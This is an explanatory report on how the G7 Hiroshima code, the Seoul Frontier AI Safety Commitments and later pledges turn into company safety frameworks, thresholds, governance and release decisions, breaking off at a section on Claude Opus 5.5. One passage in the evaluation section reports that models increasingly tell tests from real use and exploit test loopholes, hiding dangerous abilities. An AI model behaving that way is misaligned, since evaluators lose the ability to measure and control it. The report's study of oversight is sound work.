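# How Voluntary International AI Codes Become, or Fail to Become, Engineering Practice at AI Developers

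## What the voluntary codes ask AI developers to do

A voluntary code is a set of commitments by companies, or recommendations to them, with no legal penalty for breach. Since 2023, governments have drawn up several for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Two of these bear most directly on engineering work. On 30 October 2023, the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct (the G7 code), which lists 11 actions for organisations that build advanced AI. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which contain eight numbered undertakings on severe risks.

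Both texts are written in general terms, so a company has to turn them into policies, jobs, tests and records before they change how anyone builds a model.

### Why governments chose codes without penalties

Lawyers call instruments of this kind soft law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, use the term for the many AI guidelines that lack legal force, which can help a company prevent harm if it follows them but don't guarantee that it will. The opening lines of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offer "voluntary guidance". The code names no regulator, sets no deadline for companies and lists no signatories, though it mentions which kinds of organisation "may endorse" it. The Seoul commitments have named signatories and one deadline, but no court or agency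 is responsible for judging whether a signatory has kept them.

Governments chose voluntary codes partly because they could be adopted quickly. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight pledges from seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the pledges, calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again presented the pledges as immediate steps to take while regulation was on its way. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments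 from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm DWT, said binding rules would take time to pass and the pledges offered "some measure of accountability" until then. The G7 governments also asked organisations to follow their code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

A nonbinding text is also easier to revise and easier for countries with different laws to agree on. The G7 governments called their code a "living document" and let each jurisdiction apply it differently. More recently, American politics has also favored voluntary agreements. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that the US government may support voluntary cooperation even as it opposes formal global governance of AI.

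The weakness of voluntary pledges was plain early on. On the day of the first White House announcement, Fortune (2023) noted that some pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report on four major developers that had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By the time of the Seoul summit, three of the four had yet to provide access. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the UK government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

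### The 11 actions of the G7 code

In condensed form, the G7 code calls on organisations to:

1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent external testing, in particular before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after release and, "where appropriate", incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly on what each significant new system can do, where it fails, and which uses suit it or do not.
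4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Write, carry out and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Give users a way to identify AI-generated content, "where technically feasible".
8. Prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
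9. Prioritise AI systems that address problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, "where appropriate", adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the weakness. Outside evaluators do some of this work. They are government institutes or independent organisations that test a company's model or review its safety claims. Action 1 lists many risks for testers to consider, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and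 chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits set for it. The public report in action 3 is usually a system card (some developers call it a model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. Action 6 covers model weights, among other things. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Action 7 concerns provenance, which is information attached to or hidden in content to show that AI made it.

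Some version of "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualifies seven of the 11 actions. Organisations "commit" to some things, "should" do others, and are "encouraged" to do much of the rest. The effect is clearest in action 2, where the G7 encourages organisations to "consider, for example," making it easier for outsiders to report flaws, perhaps through prizes. A company could follow that wording by considering such a scheme and deciding against it. The wording on weights is firmer, as organisations should have measures that require staff to store and handle them in a secure environment with limited access. The wording is also firmer on transparency reports, which should cover "all new significant releases", although the G7 did not define "significant".

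The code also has one outright prohibition, on developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It does not set out how to decide when a risk is substantial, and the Seoul commitments deal mainly with that gap.

### The eight Seoul undertakings

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from the day of the announcement. A copy in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, names the first 16 signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia,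 Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, due in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The undertakings describe what the signatories would do:

- I. Assess risks across the model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
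- II. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them.
- III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
- IV. Set out what happens when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. In the extreme, do not develop or deploy it at all.
- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.
- VI. Adhere to I–V through internal governance, with roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.
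- VII. Be open with the public about implementation, unless disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- VIII. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The main novelty is the threshold. Most are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Under any of these definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

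Undertaking IV is the strongest commitment in either code because it describes a circumstance in which a company would not build its product. However, it depends on a threshold that the company chooses itself under undertaking II, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government only "as appropriate". The company also does the assessment. Undertaking VIII is looser still, since a signatory could satisfy it by explaining that no outsiders take part. Signatories may also change their approaches as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

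### Wording from the White House pledges

Much of this language was already in use. In July 2023 the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7 code followed three months later and repeats whole phrases from the American pledges. Both documents call for an insider threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" and for provenance data that includes "an identifier of the service or model that created the content". They also note that hacking abilities can be useful for defence.

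The G7 code is often less demanding than the White House commitments where the two differ. At the White House, companies committed to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to including AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. The G7 only encouraged organisations to consider this. It also added the phrase "where technically feasible" to the American pledge on marking content. But the G7 code is wider in scope. The White House pledges on particular models covered only those more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023, and the commitments included nothing like the G7's actions on governance policies or on protecting intellectual property in training data.

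The Seoul text draws more openly on the White House pledges. In a paragraph before the numbered undertakings, the signatories affirm eight practices, which are the eight White House pledges in their original order. One, on "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", is almost word for word the same. The signatories called these "current best practices". If that was accurate in May 2024, the Seoul commitments did not introduce red-teaming or system cards at the leading developers. At most, they spread such practices to other companies or made them harder to abandon.

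### From a clause to a working procedure

The right-hand column below lists the procedures a company would need, at a minimum, to carry out each clause, though neither code prescribes them.

| Subject | G7 code | Seoul commitments | Procedure inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Action 1 | I, II | A fixed set of tests, run at set points in training and before release, with stored results |
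| Thresholds and release | No equivalent | II, III, IV | A written limit, a comparison of test results with it, and someone with authority to stop a release |
| Red-teaming | Actions 1, 3 | I; list of best practices | Time and access for inside and outside testers, and a route from their findings to the engineers who make fixes |
| Incident log | Actions 2, 4 | Only "information sharing" | A definition of an incident, a log, a person on call, and rules on whom to tell and when |
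| Access control on weights | Action 6 | III; list of best practices | A list of staff who may reach the weights, records of each access, and regular security reviews |
| Content marking | Action 7 | List of best practices | A watermark or signed label added when the system generates content, and a tool that detects it |
| Public report | Action 3 | VII, VIII; list of best practices | A system card that is ready at release, with someone responsible for its accuracy |
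| Governance | Action 5 | VI | Named roles, a budget, staff training and a schedule for review |

The codes differ more than their shared wording suggests. The G7 code contains no thresholds, so a company could follow all 11 actions without deciding in advance what would stop a release. The Seoul commitments do not contain the word "incident" and focus much more on what a company does before a model goes wrong than on what it does afterwards.

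A clause has become engineering practice when four conditions are met, each of which appears in the codes in rudimentary form. The company has a written policy (G7 action 5). A particular person is responsible for it and has the resources to carry it out (Seoul undertaking VI). The company follows a repeatable procedure tied to a decision, so that a bad result changes what happens next (Seoul undertaking IV). The company also keeps a record that outsiders can check (G7 action 3, Seoul undertaking VII).

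A developer that promises in its safety framework to red-team every major model has adopted a policy. It can carry out that policy only if somebody runs the programme with enough staff, enough computing power and early enough access to the model. Even excellent work may still have no effect if the team reports its findings after managers have settled the launch date. If the findings do delay launches, people outside the company have only its word for that until it publishes what the testers tried, what they found and what the engineers changed.

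A company can stop at any of these steps. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation displays a formal policy that its daily work does not follow. Voluntary codes leave plenty of room for this, since a policy takes little effort to publish and is easy for others to count. Undertaking VII also lets companies withhold sensitive details, so a company that publishes little may be doing careful work or neglecting it.

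### What later meetings added

The Paris summit of February 2025 mattered to developers mostly because it was the deadline for their safety frameworks. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign its declaration, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers believed Paris had begun a shift in priorities from governance to commerce.

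The New Delhi summit of February 2026 continued that shift, although both the United States and China endorsed its declaration. Companies there signed separate voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister announced on 19 February (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026). The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* adds that the usage data is due by the next summit and that companies would probably report progress through the OECD questionnaire on the G7 code. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language pledge as a welcome, clear commitment, though a nonbinding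 one. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed severe risks, including loss of control and national security, in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

The G7's digital ministers returned to AI safety at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. The chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about frontier-model risks and incidents. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group but did not decide to create one.

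On 9 November France obtained a further pledge, signed by companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". Neither earlier code has an explicit clause of that kind. Like the earlier codes, the declaration hedges, and it qualifies the commitment to support independent evaluation twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

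The list of signatories was still changing at the time. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch page lists nine governments, adding the United Kingdom and Japan among others, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so each company still chooses its own threshold, as it did after Seoul.

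The latest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November. The UK hopes to agree it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards for discussion. So far, companies have only been asked to be transparent and offered help with testing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Chatham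 House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

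## From signing a pledge to publishing a safety framework

Each signatory to the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This was the only promise in the commitments with a deadline, and outsiders could check whether a company had kept it simply by looking for the document, whereas a company can answer that work is in progress on most of the other undertakings.

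Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. The best-known count comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has a stake in the subject because it proposed such frameworks in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve as they stood in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, draws on METR's list and still counts eight signatories without a framework.

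### Who published, and when

An asterisk marks the four companies that signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The last column shows how many of nine elements METR found in each company's policy in December 2025.

| Signatory | First framework | Paris deadline | METR's nine elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published before Seoul | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Published before Seoul | 9 |
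| Google | May 2024 | Published days before Seoul | 9 |
| Naver | 2024 | On time | 5 |
| Magic* | 2024 | Published before signing | 7 |
| Meta | February 2025 | On time | 9 |
| G42 | February 2025 | On time | 9 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | On time | 4 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | On time | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | On time | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (full) | Draft only | 6 |
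| Nvidia* | By December 2025 | Unclear | 5 |
| IBM | None; summary of existing practices | Missed | – |
| Samsung Electronics | None on severe risks; on-device AI only | Missed | – |
| Inflection AI | None | Missed | – |
| Mistral AI | None | Missed | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Missed | – |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | Missed | – |
| MiniMax* | None | Missed | – |
| 01.AI* | None | Missed | – |

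Ten of the original 16 signatories have published a safety framework, as have two of the four that joined later. No other signatory appears to have published one in 2026, although the most recent checks date from mid-year and don't cover every company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, confirms that Mistral and Zhipu had still not published one by then.

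IBM and Samsung are partial cases. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Counting both would bring the total to 14, but that would be generous because the Seoul promise was specifically about severe risks.

Mistral's lack of a published framework is harder to excuse because it was among the first signatories. It has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. That code also calls for a safety framework, so Mistral may have one that it hasn't made public.

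A company could publish on time and still fail to keep part of its promise. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, reported on 19 February 2025 that most of the 16 original signatories had fallen short on at least one component. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

### What the documents have in common

METR's nine elements give a rough idea of what companies include in their frameworks. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often they will run evaluations, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to elicitation, trying to draw out everything a model can do, for instance by removing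 its trained refusals before a test. Without elicitation, a developer may mistake a model's refusal to help for inability.

These counts are based on what companies wrote, and a vague sentence can get the same credit as a detailed procedure. METR also began the comparison in August 2024 with only three policies, so the list favours companies whose documents resemble those three.

By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia are the three companies without capability thresholds. This does not necessarily breach undertaking II, because the Seoul text does not require thresholds to be based on capabilities. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three companies grade risk instead. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context, from low to very high. Naver sorts systems into three groups and does not deploy those in the highest. Nvidia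 gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5. It is doubtful that these schemes meet the Seoul text's requirement that an outsider be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, because a rating of "high" depends heavily on who assigns it.

The companies also chose different dangers to watch for. Most cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon also cover AI that automates AI research. Cohere concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. These are real problems for its business customers, but they aren't obviously the "severe risks" governments had in mind at Seoul.

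### The three Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, has published a framework. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu said it had published its framework and was implementing it, but METR lists Zhipu among the companies that have not published one, as does the institute's 2026 index. Zhipu may have meant another document. Either way, its answer is a reason not to rely on companies' descriptions of their own compliance.

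Lack of size or public standing is a poor explanation for Zhipu's failure to publish a safety framework. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, records that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion. MiniMax and 01.AI had a better excuse in February 2025, because they had signed only three days before the summit, but that excuse no longer applies.

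Part of the explanation may be that Chinese developers are subject to different rules and have signed different pledges. Chinese regulations require providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly target content and security harms, so they don't replace a framework for catastrophic risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed AI safety commitments worded much like the Seoul commitments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They promised red-teaming, transparency about what their models can do, and internal bodies responsible for security. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

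That pledge has led to few public documents. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. The fullest Chinese framework came from an organisation that had not signed at Seoul. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" call for extra caution, and its "red lines" can restrict a model's development or release. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the framework as building on global best practice and notes that compliance with the Seoul commitments is patchy everywhere. Five of the eight companies without a framework are not Chinese.

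### Did the pledge cause the frameworks?

The leading developers published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there can't have caused them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and METR released a general proposal for such policies later that month. OpenAI published its framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. Signatories at Seoul then pledged to adopt what these three already had, which was thresholds, tests against them, and a promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate. Magic also wrote its policy before it signed, but by then the summit had made such documents an international expectation.

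The deadline almost certainly determined when Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their safety frameworks. All six published in February 2025, close to the deadline. None had published one before, although Anthropic's had been available as a model for well over a year. METR's public list of policies, dated 8 February, two days before the summit, includes five of the six. A company acting only on its own view of the risks, or on requests from customers, would have had no particular reason to publish then.

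It is harder to show that the companies would have written nothing without the pledge. Their main competitors already had frameworks, and the EU's AI Act had entered into force in 2024. Large companies also plan for rules before they take effect, so the rush in February 2025 may partly have been preparation for the EU's code of practice, which arrived that July, and California's law requiring frameworks, which followed in September. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon might well have published by the end of 2025 anyway. The pledge probably mattered more for smaller developers or those further from the frontier, which faced less of this pressure.

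Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the risk management organisation Campos founded, co-wrote G42's framework. This outside help doesn't prove that the pledge led G42 to write the framework, since Anthropic had already worked with METR, but it does show how the format spread through a small group of specialists who drafted or studied these policies. METR groups G42 with Magic as a company that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, so G42 had little immediate need for a framework, and the pledge is a plausible reason for writing one early.

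The cases of Naver and Nvidia are less clear. Naver published its framework in 2024, well before the deadline, so it may have been keeping its promise early or following its competitors. The order in which Nvidia signed and published is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Companies that never signed offer a weak comparison. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in 2026. Seven had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published a framework. The two that had not signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not published one either. This fits with the pledge having worked, but both companies are Chinese, and Zhipu, which is also Chinese, signed without publishing. In these few cases, a developer's home country predicts whether it published a framework about as well as its signature does.

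The evidence suggests that the pledge determined when at least six frameworks were published and was probably a major reason some of them exist. It had less influence on their contents, since the six include anywhere from four of METR's nine elements (Cohere) to all nine (Meta, G42 and Microsoft). Later revisions are weak evidence of the pledge's effect because by then laws gave companies another reason to write frameworks.

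### What a framework sets up inside a company

Undertaking VI requires companies to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". In the published frameworks, this usually means a person responsible for the policy, a group that reviews test results, a way to escalate issues to senior management or the board, and a way for staff to report breaches. Few companies describe all four in detail.

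Amazon sets out one of the clearer paths for handling a bad evaluation result. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the team that ran the evaluation reports it to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the planned safeguards, approve them before deployment, and consider a report on how well they work when deciding whether to launch. However, the senior vice president runs the project that the result might delay, and the executives who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's sales.

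OpenAI has a standing committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which approves the company's descriptions of possible threats, reviews evidence about each model and recommends what to do. The company records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But the group only advises, and OpenAI's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommended in 2026 that OpenAI remove that power. The institute could not identify any body at Google DeepMind that could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

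Elsewhere the authority sits at different levels:

- At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision on release to the chief scientist.
- At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide, subject to internal audit and oversight by the board.
- Nvidia raises the level of approval with the risk score. A business unit leader must approve a model that scores 4, and an independent committee one that scores 5.
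- At Naver, a working group decides which concerns to take to the board or its risk committee, which has the final say.
- Magic's engineers must tell the board immediately if a model passes the company's performance thresholds, and the board also receives a report every quarter.

Involving the board matters because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Directors depend on what managers tell them, and most frameworks don't explain what a board would need to see before it intervened.

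Developers also differ in how staff can raise concerns. Microsoft lets employees raise concerns about its framework anonymously and promises protection from retaliation. OpenAI directs them to its general policy on raising concerns and promises to investigate. xAI's framework mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, a much narrower set of cases than ordinary breaches of the policy. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

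Resources are the hardest part for outsiders to see. In the July 2025 survey, xAI reported three full-time staff in AI safety engineering and one in product safety. OpenAI said it had multiple safety teams but gave no numbers, and Zhipu treated the question as confidential. Four people could not do much of the work described in a full framework for a company training frontier models. A year later, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

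xAI's reports on its own progress have also moved around. It described its framework as being implemented in July 2025. In November the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed it as "substantially implemented", on the company's word, and by mid-2026 the institute had returned it to "in progress". xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. OpenAI's framework was still in progress at that point too, two and a half years after its first version, while the institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented. Outsiders have had little opportunity to test any of these descriptions. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of external assessments to the newness of most frameworks, the lack of public information and the absence of standardised audits.

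### Anthropic and G42 compared

Anthropic wrote its first framework eight months before Seoul, and G42 wrote its own nine months after. Both contain all nine of METR's elements, so comparing them can show how an older policy and a newer one turn the same ideas into procedures. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to May 2025. Seoul may therefore have influenced this version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

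The resemblance is strongest in the thresholds. Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. G42 asks whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Both companies separate safeguards on how people use a model from security against theft of its weights, and arrange them in levels that rise with the model's abilities. G42's list of thresholds is shorter, covering biological threats and cyberattacks, while Anthropic's also covered AI that can do AI research on its own.

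They differ more in how testing begins. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this test if its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had increased fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of improvements after training. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

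G42 starts with benchmarks, some of them public. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model that testers have already judged to be definitively below the danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. Otherwise it tests further. This saves a company behind the frontier a lot of expensive testing, but it makes G42's safety decision depend on another organisation's evaluation and on how well the benchmark predicts the dangerous ability. A model trained specially on biology could score poorly on a general benchmark and still be dangerous.

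At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions after hearing from internal teams. Changes to the policy needed approval from the board of directors, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. G42 gives oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of them has building or selling models as their main job, which is a strength of the arrangement. However, the board consists of managers rather than company directors. It refers serious breaches and proposed changes to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, and the published procedure includes no further step for referring them to the company's directors.

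Anthropic's staff could report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. The officer who received the breach reports was also responsible for making the policy work, which was an obvious weakness. Similarly, G42's governance board both oversees its framework and investigates reported breaches.

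Both companies also promised an external review about once a year. Anthropic's would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, and Anthropic said explicitly that the review would not judge the results. G42's would assess whether its framework was adequate, while its own governance board checked compliance. Neither external review would therefore establish both that the framework was adequate and that the company was following it.

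## Turning risk thresholds into evaluations and release decisions

A safety framework affects a release only if someone turns its thresholds into tests and acts on the results. Undertakings I to IV of the Seoul commitments list the steps in order, from assessing a risk to holding back a model. Action 1 of the G7 code covers only testing and safeguards, because it has no thresholds.

### From a possible harm to a release

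A developer begins by choosing a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and then describes how its model could contribute to it. This description, which the industry calls a threat model, covers who would carry out the attack, what they lack, and how much of that a model could supply. Meta's framework, one of those METR compares, separates small groups with little skill from well-resourced groups of experts. The distinction matters for testing because a model that saves an expert a week of reading may be no use to a beginner.

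The capability threshold follows from the threat model. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe damage, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

Choosing the tests is harder because no company can ask volunteers to build a weapon. Instead, a developer measures a related ability, such as answering difficult biology questions. It may also run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic used both methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. A high score shows that a model has some components of a dangerous ability, and the developer has to infer whether a real attacker could combine them.

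A low score means little unless the testers have tried to draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company tests a version without safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability, and a version with safeguards to see what the public will experience. Even tests without safeguards have limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

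Someone then has to decide whether the results show the ability described in the threshold, and a score in the dangerous range isn't always enough to show it. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top to be distinguished, and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic must have known about the simulated people before it ran the test.

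If a model crosses a risk threshold, its safeguards need to be tested too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that, ideally, once a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching level, and the developer pauses if it can't. OpenAI's framework has a version of this rule without the numbers. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

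At the end of this process, the executives or directors responsible can release the model, hold it back, or release it with some abilities blocked. Blocking has become common. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

### How three developers word the same threshold

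The table below compares thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The others come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which were current when METR compared them in December 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

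| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploying it | None given |
| Anthropic, higher (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
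| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention | None given |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios | A world without generative AI |

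A model that helped only with creating a known threat could cross OpenAI's High threshold but stay below Anthropic's lower threshold, although the two look almost the same. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating the threat, while Anthropic's also requires that the person could deploy the weapon and that the weapon could do catastrophic damage.

Google DeepMind bases its threshold on expected harm, which combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. In principle, this is the closest of the three to a risk threshold in insurance or nuclear regulation. It is also the hardest to test, because the company has to estimate how attackers would behave as well as what its model can do.

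The point of comparison matters because if a developer compared each new model with the AI tools already on the market, every release could seem to add little danger, even if the total increase had become large. Fixing the comparison at 2021 or 2023 prevents this.

Anthropic defines its higher threshold in more detail than the others. A well-resourced team means something like a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and the specialists whom the model replaces would number in the hundreds worldwide. These details help, but people can reasonably disagree about when a model can "functionally substitute" for such a specialist, which is the central criterion.

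The Seoul commitments allow a company's home government to have a say, but none of the five wordings shows whether it did. Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It mentions national regulation as one form this could take.

### The decisions on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

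Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower biology threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2.

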